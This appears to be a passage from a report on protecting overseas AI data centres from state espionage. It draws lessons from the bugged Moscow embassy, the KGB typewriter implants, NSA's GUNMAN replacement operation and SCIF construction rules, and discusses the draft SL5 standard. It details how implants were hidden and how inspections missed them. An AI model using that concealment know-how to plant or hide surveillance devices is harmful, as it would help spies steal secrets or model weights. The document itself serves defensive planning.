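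Soviet workers had also filled the concrete with rubbish, including unconnected diodes, wrenches and pipes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. One standard search tool beams radio waves at a wall and detects the distinctive echo from electronic parts such as diodes, even when they have no power. A loose diode sets off this tool just as a working bug does, and a wrench sets off a metal detector. After each false alarm, the inspectors had to either break open a load-bearing column or leave something unexplained inside it.

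It is unclear how much of the system worked. The committee called it the largest and most skilful bugging operation in history but kept the details secret. Hartman was less impressed, recalling that a couple of suspicious objects turned out to be old cigarette packets caught in the cement. This account is not neutral, because Hartman had opposed much of the tightening of security in Moscow and a presidential panel blamed the ambassador for lax security at the old embassy. But Hartman agreed that the Americans never learned how the system was supposed to work. One theory was that the KGB would aim microwaves at the building and pick up conversations from its vibrations.

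In August 2025 the Seabees' museum in California unveiled some of the physical evidence, a section of one of the concrete columns. *Seabee Museum unveils Cold War artifact from Moscow Bug House* (Verbis, 2025) reports that Seabees monitoring the site had noticed inconsistencies in the construction as the precast columns went up.

### Why nobody could clear the building

The Americans planned to find and neutralise the bugs, assuming that they were better at detection than the Soviets were at concealment. Schlesinger told the Senate in 1987 that this had once been true, but that the gap had closed and the Soviets were ahead in some areas. The Soviets did not need better electronics, because they had years to hide simple devices wherever they chose. Microphones that the Americans removed from their consulate in Leningrad had apparently worked there for decades.

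In a second statement in *Embassy Moscow*, Hyde (1990) explains why further searching achieved so little. The KGB was known for redundancy and would even transcribe the same conversation from two different sensors, so removing one device might not make a room safe. It might also have meant some devices to be found, so that the Americans would believe they had found them all. Many of the devices were inside structural parts, so removing them weakened the building. Engineers grew worried about its stability while work was still under way on the lower five floors. The best-hidden devices were probably on the top three, where the secret work was to take place.

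Senator William Cohen, vice-chairman of the Senate committee, said it would take two to five years just to learn whether anyone could neutralise the bugs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *SPYING. Panel*. The committee voted 15 to 0 to recommend demolishing the chancery. It argued that the $23 million already spent was no reason to spend more on a building that nobody would trust.

In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, the reformer then running the KGB, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, a thick file of plans for the bugging and a case of the devices used. Bakatin hoped the United States could now finish the building and move in. Strauss thought the gesture was sincere but, as Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts, told Bakatin that people would assume the KGB had revealed three-quarters of the bugs and kept the rest secret.

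Strauss's objection would have applied to any set of plans. The Americans could use the file to confirm a device that it showed, but they could not confirm that the file was complete without searching the whole building, which they had already failed to do. The file also contained only what Bakatin's subordinates had chosen to give their new chief, and hardliners were accusing him of treason for passing it on. A developer would face the same problem if a host government admitted to tampering with a data centre and offered a list of the changes.

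### Demolition or partial rebuilding

The United States took nine years after the lockout to choose a remedy. The first estimates for the main plans come from the U.S. State Department, and the later ones from Hyde and GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990).

| Plan | Main supporters | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bugs | President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1987 | $80 million |
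| Replace the top floors and add an annex | Schlesinger, 1987 | $35 million in 1987; $202 million by 1990 for three floors without the annex |
| Demolish and rebuild | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1987; President Reagan, 1988; the Bush administration, 1989 | $160 million in an early engineering study; $270 million by 1990 |
| Finish the building for unclassified work and build a secure annex | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 1990 | $320 million to $350 million |

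Security requirements accounted for most of the $270 million. Congress refused to provide the money in 1990, partly because tearing down a nearly new building looked wasteful. Hyde objected to putting even unclassified work in the bugged structure, because staff could not be expected to guard every word all day, and their talk about schedules, personalities and quarrels would help the KGB decide whom to recruit. The embassy did need secure space, since the KGB had already gained access to secrets in the old building through bugged typewriters and a Marine guard.

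According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bills Soviets for $29 Million on Embassy Building*, the United States also claimed $29 million from the Soviets for poor workmanship and delays, and considered a further claim for the bugging. It kept the Soviets, and later the Russians, out of their new chancery on Mount Alto until 1994.

The United States eventually chose partial rebuilding because the embassy was short of space and Congress wanted to save money. In June 1992 Russia agreed to let Americans build to an American design with American materials, and Congress set aside $240 million. According to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow, contractors removed the top of the building down to the sixth-floor slab (one floor lower in the State Department's history) and added four new floors and a penthouse. The fifth floor became a transition between the old structure and the secure area above. The old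 floors below housed public and less sensitive work.

The architects and builders had Top Secret clearances, and the building firms made their workers sign secrecy oaths. Armed American guards escorted materials and furniture from Finland. The contractors' first crews arrived in January 1997 to dismantle the top floors, new construction began that September, and the State Department approved the building for use on 5 May 2000. By then the project had cost more than $370 million. GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987) put the State Department's original estimate for the whole complex, including housing, at $75 million to $100 million.

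Hyde, who supported a complete rebuild, conceded that nobody could swear that a new building would be free of bugs or stay that way. The aim was to avoid a structure full of devices and to make any later attempt to bug it riskier and easier to catch.

The State Department also created a construction security programme, with a site security manager, Seabees and cleared guards for each project. The department's buildings office resisted, fearing delays and higher costs, and wanted the security officers to report to it. In December 1989, within five years of the lockout, the department gave that office control of the programme, which put the people responsible for finishing buildings on time back in charge of construction security.

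### The tunnel under the Soviet embassy

The Soviet embassy in Washington is the obvious model for protecting a building during construction. American intelligence tried to bug it too, and Hartman recalled that its workers put small microphones in various bricks. The Soviets found every one and displayed them at a press conference, which suggests that their close supervision worked well against devices hidden in building materials.

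Soviet monitors at the Soviet embassy in Washington controlled what came through the gates and what went into the walls, but not the ground beneath or the neighbouring houses. In March 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the FBI and the NSA had built a secret tunnel under the embassy to eavesdrop on it, at a cost of several hundred million dollars. If Sheymov was right about the tunnel to the foundations, the KGB had planned the same approach in Moscow.

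American investigators believed that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, had told the Soviets about the tunnel. If so, the Soviets learned of it from a source inside the FBI rather than from their precautions on the site. The American government has not published what the tunnel collected, so the tunnel is not evidence that the embassy lost any secrets, but it shows that a government can supervise builders strictly and still be vulnerable to digging from a neighbouring property. An AI developer in Abu Dhabi would be in a worse position than the Soviets were in Washington, because it has no intelligence service of its own to recruit someone who knows about the digging.

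### The same mistakes in a data centre

Data centre builders often order power rooms, cooling plant or even whole server halls as prefabricated modules to save time. A developer that accepted such modules from a local contractor, without its own inspectors at the factory, would repeat the most damaging mistake made in Moscow. A module may hide an implant even better than a concrete column could, because it contains wiring, control electronics and network cable. The implant could draw power from the building and look like one more circuit board among thousands.

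Controlling how the modules are made and delivered would be safer than relying on a search when they arrive, which was the State Department's plan for the chancery. The developer could pick modules at random from ordinary production, have cleared inspectors watch their assembly, and seal and escort them to the site. Modules are easier to open than concrete, and the developer can compare several supposedly identical ones. But the contractor may have altered them all in the same way, so an inspector needs a trustworthy example for comparison.

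Matching the Soviet level of supervision would be expensive. At 30 monitors per 100 workers, a site with 5,000 workers would need 1,500 monitors. A developer could reasonably concentrate monitors in the server halls, cable routes and network rooms, but it would then have to restrict movement between those areas and the rest of the site. The drawings would be hard to disguise, because electricity and cooling requirements show where the accelerators will stand. However, the developer could leave the rooms that will hold encryption keys unlabelled, and wait until the contractor has left to decide which halls will run its most valuable models.

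A bug hidden in a data centre could pick up an administrator's password or private conversations that help a spy choose whom to recruit. A microphone could not capture a model's weights, but a bug could pick up an encryption key, which is tiny by comparison. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key.

The State Department owned the Moscow building and could lock the workers out. At Stargate UAE, G42 reportedly pays for the buildings and probably owns the chips, so OpenAI may have no right to stop work, open a wall or reject a module unless its contract grants one. A developer should secure those rights before the contractor starts, while it can still choose another site. It can also refuse to send the weights until the building passes inspection. But billions of dollars' worth of accelerators would then sit idle, and its managers would feel the same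 pressure to keep to the schedule that American officials gave in to in Moscow.

In Moscow, the State Department eventually confined its secrets to a few floors built by cleared Americans and gave up on securing the rest. This would be hard to copy in a data centre. A developer could protect the rooms that hold its keys this way, but the weights are in the memory of every group of accelerators that serves the model. Unless the chips themselves can protect the weights, trusted builders would be needed for every hall where the model runs.

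## Building and accrediting a secure site abroad under American rules

American rules for facilities abroad that hold government secrets set out who may build them, who must watch the builders, and who decides whether the finished rooms can hold secrets. They address several of the failures in Moscow. Cleared Americans must close up the walls, and an official must approve a written security plan before anyone awards a building contract. The rules protect government secrets, so they don't cover a commercial data centre that holds model weights. A developer could adopt them voluntarily, but some depend on information and powers that only the government has.

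### Which rules are in force

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the basic rules in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive usually called ICD 705. It requires the agencies to keep their most closely held intelligence in accredited rooms or buildings called SCIFs. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the practical detail. One chapter covers foreign sites under an ambassador's authority, such as embassies, and another covers all other foreign sites. The second chapter is the better model for a commercial data centre, because no ambassador is in charge of one.

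The newest edition of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications* is apparently version 1.5.1, from July 2021. It added a chapter on hosting officers from close allies inside American SCIFs and left the construction rules unchanged.

Accounts of what has happened since then conflict. A law firm's alert, *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), described a major overhaul in 2025 that made radio shielding compulsory in walls, ceilings and doors. Fisher's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) mentions only a memorandum of January 2025 that gave every SCIF in the United States until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), by the property company Cushman & Wakefield, reports that the government withdrew its demand for compliance plans on 4 May 2026, that version 1.5.1 still applies, and that a revision is coming.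 Probably officials told owners of older facilities to modernise, the industry expected a stricter standard to follow, and the government dropped the timetable before issuing such a standard. A developer designing a site now should still allow for more shielding, because Stolley and colleagues expected that many existing SCIFs would have to be completely rebuilt to add it.

### Threat categories

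Planners start with the State Department's Security Environment Threat List, which rates the threat of technical espionage, such as bugging, in each location. They use this rating and the building's vulnerability to put the project in one of three categories.

| | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and building | High or critical threat, highly vulnerable building | High threat, less vulnerable building | Low or medium threat |
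| When monitors start watching uncleared workers | When work starts on the SCIF, main utilities or adjoining public and office areas | As in Category I | When work starts on the SCIF or main utilities |
| Clearance for finishing work | Top Secret | Top Secret | Secret |
| Keeping secrets outside safes | Only with the agency head's approval, in a vault, with cleared Americans present day and night | Only with the agency head's approval and cleared Americans present day and night | Only with cleared Americans present day and night |
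| Technical inspection of a new SCIF | Compulsory | If the accrediting official requires it | If the accrediting official requires it |

The threat list is classified, and any document that links a threat level to a named city is normally classified too, so a private developer cannot look up the category for Abu Dhabi. The developer could ask the US government for advice, but if it got no answer, planning for Category I would be safer.

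Countries other than the host can also threaten a site. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center tells planners to identify who occupies neighbouring buildings, and warns that a site may need extra protection if countries skilled in technical espionage have diplomats in the area. A rival with an embassy in a friendly capital could use it as a base for stealing model weights through the host country.

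### Builders, monitors and guards

The accrediting official, who will later decide whether the SCIF can hold secrets, joins the project before design begins. A site security manager writes the construction security plan, which covers site access, the handling of drawings, any demolition, and the number of escorts for each group of workers. The accrediting official must approve the plan before the agency awards the contract, while the agency can still change the terms or choose another builder.

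During construction, the site security manager can enter at any hour, inspects the work periodically, and keeps a list of everyone who has worked there. If a worker leaves in unusual circumstances, the manager reports it so that counter-intelligence officers can investigate. A rule like this would have drawn attention to the engineer in Moscow who helped design the American embassy and then returned to the Soviet Union.

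American citizens working for American firms do the general construction. Americans with security clearances do the finishing work, which includes closing up walls, sealing wallboard and painting. This is the last stage at which a worker can easily hide something inside a wall or a colleague can easily see it.

On military bases, the accrediting official can make an exception and let foreign firms do general construction, but nobody from a country with a critical technical threat rating may work on a SCIF. Uncleared workers can also lay the main utilities if monitors watch the points where the lines enter and the filling of every trench. The site security manager checks foreign workers against American intelligence files and, through official contacts, against the host's police records. The police records help identify spies from a third country but are nearly worthless for identifying the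 host's own.

The monitors, called construction surveillance technicians, hold Top Secret clearances and are trained in both surveillance and the building trades, so they can recognise a pipe or weld that should not be there. A project does not need them if all its builders hold Top Secret clearances. In Categories I and II, the builders who do the finishing work must hold Top Secret clearances even if technicians monitor the site.

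Cleared American guards control the gates, search uncleared workers and vehicles, and check the site for forbidden items. Local guards can help with searches if a cleared American supervises them, but they cannot move around the site alone.

The main obstacle for a private developer is that only the US government can grant these clearances. A company can hire American builders and investigate their backgrounds, but it cannot search the CIA's files. Stargate UAE departs even further from this approach because an Emirati company is building it.

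### Walls and alarms

The standard SCIF wall is similar to an ordinary office partition, with three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs and sound insulation between the studs. Stronger versions add either half-inch plywood or steel mesh fixed to the studs every six inches. The specifications treat these stronger walls as able to resist a break-in for five minutes.

This delay makes sense only alongside the alarm rules. If staff lock all secret material in approved safes, guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, because an intruder who gets through the wall still has to open a safe. If material is left out in the room, guards must arrive within 5 minutes.

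Accelerators cannot run inside a safe, so a hall whose machines hold weights in memory would count as open storage, which the rules discourage in Categories I and II. In Category I the hall would also have to be a vault, typically with walls, floor and ceiling of reinforced concrete at least eight inches thick. Builders could manage the concrete, but the openings would be harder because builders must keep holes in floors and ceilings to a minimum under the specifications, and a hall full of accelerators needs thick power cables and large cooling pipes.

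Five minutes of delay would help against burglars or a small team of spies, but would do little against the host's police, who could bring heavier tools and detain the guards.

### Certification of embassy projects since 1987

Embassy projects need a further approval in Washington. In December 1987, two years after the Americans locked the Soviet workers out of the Moscow site, Congress passed a law on construction security, reproduced in U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Before work starts on a foreign building for classified activities, the Secretary of State must certify three things to the foreign affairs committees of both houses:

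- the department has taken adequate steps to secure the construction project;
- the building will protect both classified information and the people who work there;
- a plan exists for checking and maintaining security after the building opens.

The secretary must consult the head of American intelligence before certifying a project. The intelligence chief must put any objection in writing, and the committees' chairmen can read it. The law gives the intelligence chief no veto and does not require Congress to vote. But Sheymov's warning about the Moscow embassy would have been harder to ignore if the secretary had needed to certify the project despite a written objection.

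The U.S. Department of State's *Construction Security Certification Program* (2002) explains how the department carried out the law then. Projects costing $1 million or more, and all new office buildings, went to Congress, while the department approved smaller projects internally. Each new building had at least two accreditation inspections. The first, around the start of work, included a technical inspection for comparison with later ones. The final inspection was done while the contractor was still on site and could fix faults. Where possible, inspectors also came about halfway through, once the outer walls, windows and doors were in place but before the interior was finished.

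The department's buildings office regained control of construction security in 1989 and was still responsible for it in 2002. But the diplomatic security bureau ran the inspections, and the buildings office had to resolve the bureau's findings before certifying the building for occupation. This gave people who did not have to meet the construction schedule a say in whether the building was ready. Inspectors who disagreed with their colleagues could attach a minority report.

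Emergency repairs were a weak point. If a building or the secrets inside it were in danger, staff could order repairs in its secure areas without telling Washington first, though they had to report afterwards who did the work and how they had supervised it. Under such a rule, a host could cut a data centre's power and then supply the repair crew. A developer should have its own repair team and spare parts on site before it loads any weights.

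Congress also restricted who can build. Only American companies, or joint ventures with majority American ownership, can win diplomatic projects worth more than $25 million or involving anything beyond basic technical security, provided at least three qualified bidders compete. According to the U.S. Code, Congress loosened these conditions in December 2024. It raised the threshold from $10 million and cut the share of on-site supervisors who must be American citizens from 80 per cent to 65, presumably to attract more bidders. A developer that needed trusted American builders for a much larger site would recruit from the same limited group.

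### How many monitors a gigawatt site would need

The specifications let each site security manager set the ratio of escorts to builders. Two Soviet-era embassy projects provide a rough range. The Americans in Moscow had one monitor for every 20 to 40 workers, and the Soviets in Washington had about 30 for every 100.

Suppose a gigawatt data centre has 5,000 workers at its peak. The real number depends on how quickly the owner wants to build and how many parts arrive prefabricated. The site would need 125 to 250 monitors at the American ratio and 1,500 at the Soviet ratio.

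The developer needs far fewer monitors if it applies the Soviet ratio only to the building that will hold the most valuable weights. A gigawatt site might consist of ten buildings of 100 megawatts each, the size of the first two at Stargate UAE. If a tenth of the workers are constructing the building for the most valuable model, those 500 workers need 150 monitors. The developer could supervise the other 4,500 workers at the American ratio and use the other nine buildings for models no better than the best open ones.

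| Area under strict supervision | Monitors there | Monitors elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 125–250 | 125–250 |
| Rooms for encryption keys and network equipment (50 workers) | 15 | 124–248 | 139–263 |
| One building in ten (500 workers) | 150 | 113–225 | 263–375 |
| Whole site (5,000 workers) | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

Protecting only the key and network rooms is cheapest, but it is enough only if the chips can protect the weights in the halls. Protecting one building is more realistic for a developer that does not yet trust its chips to do that, but it leaves only a tenth of the site's computing power available for the developer's best model.

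The secure building would also need its own fence, and preferably its own power and cooling equipment, so that a loosely supervised worker next door could not get in through a shared duct. Monitors would have to stay after the building opened, because construction would continue around it. At Stargate UAE, construction crews could be working beside live servers for a year or more.

Guards are a separate expense because they have to be present at night. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which requires at least four people, or closer to five after allowing for holidays and illness. Twenty such posts would require about 100 guards.

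Money is unlikely to be the limiting factor. If each monitor cost $250,000 a year, 1,500 of them would cost $375 million a year, or about $1.1 billion over three years. That is about 3 per cent of Epoch AI's cost estimate for the full Stargate UAE cluster. It would be harder to find 1,500 people who know both construction and espionage and are willing to spend years in Abu Dhabi. Even 150 would be difficult to find without help from the US government.

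### What a clean inspection proves

A technical inspection that finds nothing is weaker evidence of a clean building than it sounds. Suppose a developer thinks a building has a 50 per cent chance of containing an implant, and an inspection has a 30 per cent chance of finding an implant if there is one. Out of 100 such buildings, 50 contain implants, and the inspectors catch 15 of those. The other 35 pass, along with the 50 clean buildings. Since 35 of the 85 buildings that pass have an implant, passing the inspection lowers the developer's estimate only from 50 per cent to about 41 per cent.

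If *p* is the probability of an implant before the inspection and *d* is the chance that the inspection detects an implant if there is one, the probability of an implant after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Probability before inspection | Chance of detection | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 7% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% |

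These inputs are invented, and real detection rates are secret, but the example shows why control over the builders matters so much. A developer whose supervision cuts the initial probability of an implant to 10 per cent is about as safe before any inspection as one that starts at 50 per cent and hires inspectors who catch nine implants in ten.

Repeated inspections help only if each has a new chance of finding an implant. If three independent inspections, each with a 30 per cent chance of detecting an implant, find nothing, a 50 per cent probability that the site contains one falls to about 26 per cent. But if the inspectors' equipment cannot detect that kind of implant, a third visit with the same equipment adds nothing. Inspectors learn more by using different methods, or by coming while the walls are still open.

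A clean inspection is also better evidence against many implants than against one. If a building contained ten implants, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would find at least one about 97 per cent of the time. A clean result therefore makes it unlikely that the building is as full of devices as the Moscow embassy was. At the same detection rate, however, inspectors would miss a single implant 70 per cent of the time, and one well-placed device might be enough to capture an encryption key.

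The calculation also holds only if inspectors can explain every false alarm, which they could not do in Moscow. It applies only to the day of the inspection, since a repair crew can install a device the following week.

### The SL5 Standard of 2026

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts the SCIF rules to data centres. It is a draft, version 0.1, from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. It describes how to protect against operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach this level within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on what takes longest to change, including buildings and chips.

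It adopts ICD 705's layered defences, its continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, and its alarm response times of five and 15 minutes. It also adopts the separation between "Red Zones", where machines can reach protected information, and "Black Zones", where there is no network path to it. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them. People enter a Red Zone through a pair of interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else.

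The draft changes three of the government's arrangements. It replaces classified information with model weights and related secrets, and government clearances with the company's own vetting at five levels of sensitivity. The company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building.

It also adds a smaller protected area within the secure network, called a "Weight Enclave", which contains only the machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave stays within one facility. Its machines run only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and they sit in shielded racks inside the shielded building. Only people vetted to the highest level can enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. This resembles the zone in the staffing example, but an enclave still has to include every accelerator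 that runs a protected model.

The draft does not fit an overseas site that serves customers. It is written mainly for a company whose AI systems are close to automating their own research, so the secure network supports training and internal use and has no external connections. In Abu Dhabi, a developer could adopt the rules on buildings and staff but could not claim to meet the whole standard. The section on facilities also does not settle who may build to ICD 705, and it has no separate provisions for a site whose host might be hostile.

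Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether the private vetting in their draft can ever be sufficient. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new laws to involve the government. They also think that ICD 705 may need updating, with extra rules for AI data centres. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, but it states that this does not imply endorsement. The experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation would probably reject the draft's basic aim.

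The SCIF rules may also be a poor match for some of the work. Much of their content is about stopping conversations from being overheard through walls, which matters in an administrator's office but much less in a noisy server hall. The draft partly addresses this by letting companies apply only a subset of ICD 705, depending on whether they fear just the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of research. It does not specify exactly which requirements belong in each subset, so two companies could claim to follow the same standard and build quite different halls.

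### Who could accredit a private site

Under ICD 705, the head of an intelligence agency accredits SCIFs or delegates that power to a single named official. That official cannot approve exceptions to the requirements and has to ask the agency head or another senior person for them. The agency must report any approved exception to the counterintelligence centre within 30 days.

A private company needs a government sponsor to have a SCIF, according to Adamo Security's *An overview of what’s required for the construction of a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility*. The sponsor, usually an agency with a contract for classified work, shows that the company needs access to classified information and advises on the building. A developer serving ordinary customers in Abu Dhabi has no sponsor. An American agency that wanted to do classified work there might sponsor part of the site, but its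 approval would not cover the neighbouring halls.

The SL5 draft avoids this problem by letting the company approve its own building, but this gives up the independence of the government system. A site security manager who wrote the security plan and supervised construction would be judging their own work. A chief security officer is less involved in construction, but works for executives who lose money every day that finished halls stand empty.

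The outside auditors that leading American developers agreed to hire in 2026 could fill part of the gap. A competent auditor can check whether the developer had a right to inspect the work, whether monitors were present when builders closed the walls, and whether anyone entered without an escort. But an ordinary auditing firm would not have the classified threat list or counter-intelligence files on workers. It would also need specialists in technical inspection, and the developer it was auditing would pay its fees.

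When an auditor starts matters as much as the auditor's expertise. An auditor who starts before the first building contract is signed can reject a weak security plan and send inspectors while the walls are open. After construction, the auditor can still read the records and order a search, but this may barely change the estimated probability of an implant.

Governments also find it hard to keep outside assessment on schedule. In August 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification programme for contractors, which was due to begin on 10 November and would have relied much more on outside assessors. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that contractors must continue to assess themselves while a task force reviews the programme. A private scheme for AI data centres could meet the same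 resistance, and no law would require companies to comply with it.

The most practical arrangement may be for the US government to advise on the threat and check key workers against its files, for an independent team to inspect the site from the start, and for the developer to pay for both. The inspectors would need the power to stop weights from reaching the site, which the developer could give them by requiring their approval before anyone releases the decryption keys. If inspectors disagreed with an approval, their objection should go to the developer's board and to the government, much as the intelligence chief's written objection to an embassy goes to Congress.

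The approval should also expire after a fixed period, and sooner if an uncleared repair crew has entered a protected hall or a new owner has taken over the building. A data centre changes faster than an office because technicians replace its servers and construction continues around it. Adamo Security's *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022* reports that in 2022 the government added expiry dates to some SCIF accreditations, after which the holder needs a new letter to keep operating.

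## Buying, shipping and checking equipment

A building that passes every inspection can still be compromised later if its own staff install a machine that already contains an implant. Between 1976 and 1984, the American embassy in Moscow installed at least 13 bugged electric typewriters in the old building it used while the new chancery was being built. The implants show that a host country needs little time with a crate to tamper with the equipment inside. The NSA's response, called GUNMAN, included replacing the embassy's equipment, and that operation is a practical example of how to deliver servers securely.

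### How the implants read a typewriter

The IBM Selectric typewriter prints with a metal ball that carries all the characters. For each letter, the ball turns and tilts to a particular position. Six thin metal arms control the position, and each arm either moves or stays still, so each position has its own pattern of arm movements.

According to Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, the KGB read these patterns by replacing the six arms with copies that had strong magnets in their tips, and an aluminium bar under the keyboard with a hollow one containing six magnetic sensors. The sensors detected which arms had moved, even through the aluminium. The bar looked solid, and even a trained IBM engineer could not have told it from the original.

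The implant compressed each pattern to four bits, stored eight characters and sent them to a nearby listening post in one short radio burst. Four bits allow only 16 combinations, so some letters probably shared a code, and the Soviets would have worked out the text from the frequency of letters in English. The implant could not detect spaces or hyphens, but text is still readable without them.

Each burst held 32 bits. That is far too little for stealing weights, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit into eight bursts.

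The NSA's engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install the implant in half an hour. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the agency's history of the case, Soviet intelligence most likely installed it while Soviet customs officers held the typewriters. The FBI found no sign that an American had helped. Couriers escorted the embassy's cipher machines, but the typewriters travelled by ordinary channels with the office furniture.

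The KGB may also have known which typewriters to choose. Crypto Museum suggests that it looked for machines modified to reduce stray radio signals, since these would probably handle secrets. The numbers fit this theory. The NSA first removed 44 typewriters from the most sensitive parts of the embassy, and six of them (14 per cent) contained implants. Later searches found implants in seven of the embassy's other typewriters, probably 3 to 4 per cent of them, given that the embassy needed about 250 in all. A host that could tell which servers would hold encryption keys could target them in the same way.

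### Why inspectors missed them

In 1978 American inspectors found an antenna in an embassy chimney and could not explain it. A technician then examined the typewriters but X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the capacitor that starts the motor, assuming that any implant would use mains power. The early implants ran on batteries, so this check would have missed them. Maneki dates the arrival of the first mains-powered implant to November 1977, so the technician may also have overlooked a typewriter whose implant this method could have detected.

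Routine sweeps failed for other reasons. Some of the search teams' equipment dated from the 1950s and could not detect the implants' short bursts. The implants transmitted in the same band as Soviet television stations, and their operators could switch them off when a search team arrived. The designers had also filtered out the echo that one standard search tool uses to find electronic parts.

The search that succeeded began after an ally warned the NSA in August 1983 that it had found an implant in equipment at its own embassy. Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and the equipment as a teleprinter. The NSA's analysts concluded that the Soviets must have built more than one implant, because making the parts required a large, modern manufacturing base. President Reagan approved the search in February 1984, a month after the last four bugged typewriters had reached Moscow.

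Developers buy similar servers from the same few manufacturers, so an implant found at one company's site could be the best warning available to the others. A company that finds one may want to keep quiet to protect its reputation. Developers should therefore agree in advance on how to share such discoveries.

### Replacing ten tons of equipment

The NSA decided to replace almost everything in the embassy that plugged into a wall and examine the old equipment in the United States. Its staff had 100 days. The embassy had no central inventory, and the wiring diagrams often did not match the machines the manufacturers had delivered. The agency bought about 40 per cent of the replacements and took the rest from its own and other stocks. It could find only 50 typewriters that suited the Soviet power supply, so it started with the most sensitive offices.

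Staff prepared the new equipment in four guarded trailers at the agency's headquarters. They tested every item, because there would be no time for repairs in Moscow. They then took each one apart, X-rayed it and kept the images so that inspectors could compare them with the machine when it came back from the field. They coated some components with a material that would show if anyone had touched them.

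The packaging gave several more chances to detect tampering:

- The NSA sealed equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not reproduce.
- The crates had a burlap wrapping that marked them as diplomatic cargo, exempt from Soviet customs inspection.
- The staples in the burlap and the seals on the straps carried microscopic marks.
- Light sensors in the trailers recorded the dates when anyone opened a door.

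Two cleared couriers flew with the equipment to Frankfurt on a military aircraft, and Americans guarded it in a warehouse there. Lufthansa flights then took it to Moscow in stages. After the first day of deliveries, the Soviets switched off the embassy's lift for "preventive maintenance", and staff had to carry most of the equipment by hand. They stored it overnight in the attic, with alarms to alert the Marine guards. Most employees believed they were getting an upgrade, but Ambassador Hartman learned the truth from a handwritten note.

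About 10 tons of equipment went in and 11 tons came out, though some accounts attribute the difference to bags of sensitive rubbish. The NSA knew of no interference in either direction. Around 25 people then searched the old equipment six days a week. On 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil in a typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the whole machine and found the implant in the bar. The Soviets had improved the later implants by running them from the mains, but this involved changing the switch, which led to the discovery.

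A developer can copy most of these steps. The reference X-rays are probably the most useful, because inspectors can check a machine against them for as long as it is in service, while a seal gives evidence about only one journey. The developer could bring a random selection of working servers home each year and compare them with their X-rays.

Companies cannot use diplomatic bags, so customs officers in Abu Dhabi, for example, can open any crate a developer ships. A technician may need only half an hour alone with a crate to tamper with the equipment inside. Before choosing a site, a developer should get the host government to agree that officers will open crates only at the data centre, with the developer's courier watching. A determined host could still break the agreement, but the developer would know which crates to distrust.

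Scale is the other difficulty. A hundred thousand accelerators, at 72 to a rack, fill about 1,400 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. Together they weigh over a hundred times as much as the equipment the NSA sent to Moscow. The NSA used more than 10,000 sheets of X-ray film on that smaller load, when the manufacturer was making only about 3,000 sheets a year.

### The SCIF rules for materials

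The American rules for secure facilities abroad deal with the volume of material by sorting it by whether inspectors can check it. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center calls material "inspectable" if an approved method, such as X-ray, ultrasound or cutting a sample open, would reveal a hidden device. If a site lacks the equipment for such a test, the material counts as non-inspectable there.

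| | Inspectable materials | Non-inspectable materials |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | From American suppliers freely; from the host or a third country with advance approval | From American suppliers or other approved channels; exceptionally, at random from local shelves |
| Transport | Ordinary freight, if inspectors check the goods on arrival | Constant control by a courier, or packaging that reveals tampering |
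| Storage | Locked room or container under American control after inspection | The same, from the moment of arrival |
| If someone may have tampered with them | Inspect before use | Never use in the secure area |

An escorted shipment counts as compromised as soon as the courier loses physical custody or sight of it. An unescorted shipment counts as compromised if the packaging shows tampering or the journey departs unacceptably from the approved plan. Suspicion of compromise is enough to reject a shipment. No one may buy material for either kind of shipment from countries that the US government rates as a critical technical threat.

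When buying non-inspectable goods locally, cleared Americans choose from the stock of several suppliers, typically three or more, without giving advance notice or mentioning a secure facility. They should also avoid returning to the same shop, since a foreign intelligence service could notice the pattern and plant tampered goods there.

Under another rule, cleared Americans may pick items at random for the secure area from general building materials delivered for a larger project. They may take up to 25 per cent of the materials in Categories I and II and 35 per cent in Category III, and may exceed these limits only if inspectors can check each item. The limits restrict how much of an ordinary delivery can go into the secure area, so a spy who alters one item cannot count on its ending up there.

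Random selection gives limited protection against a spy who alters several items. If staff randomly select a quarter of a large delivery for the secure area, a single altered item has a 25 per cent chance of getting in, but a spy who alters ten items has about a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one in. Random selection mainly increases the number of implants that a spy must make and risk losing.

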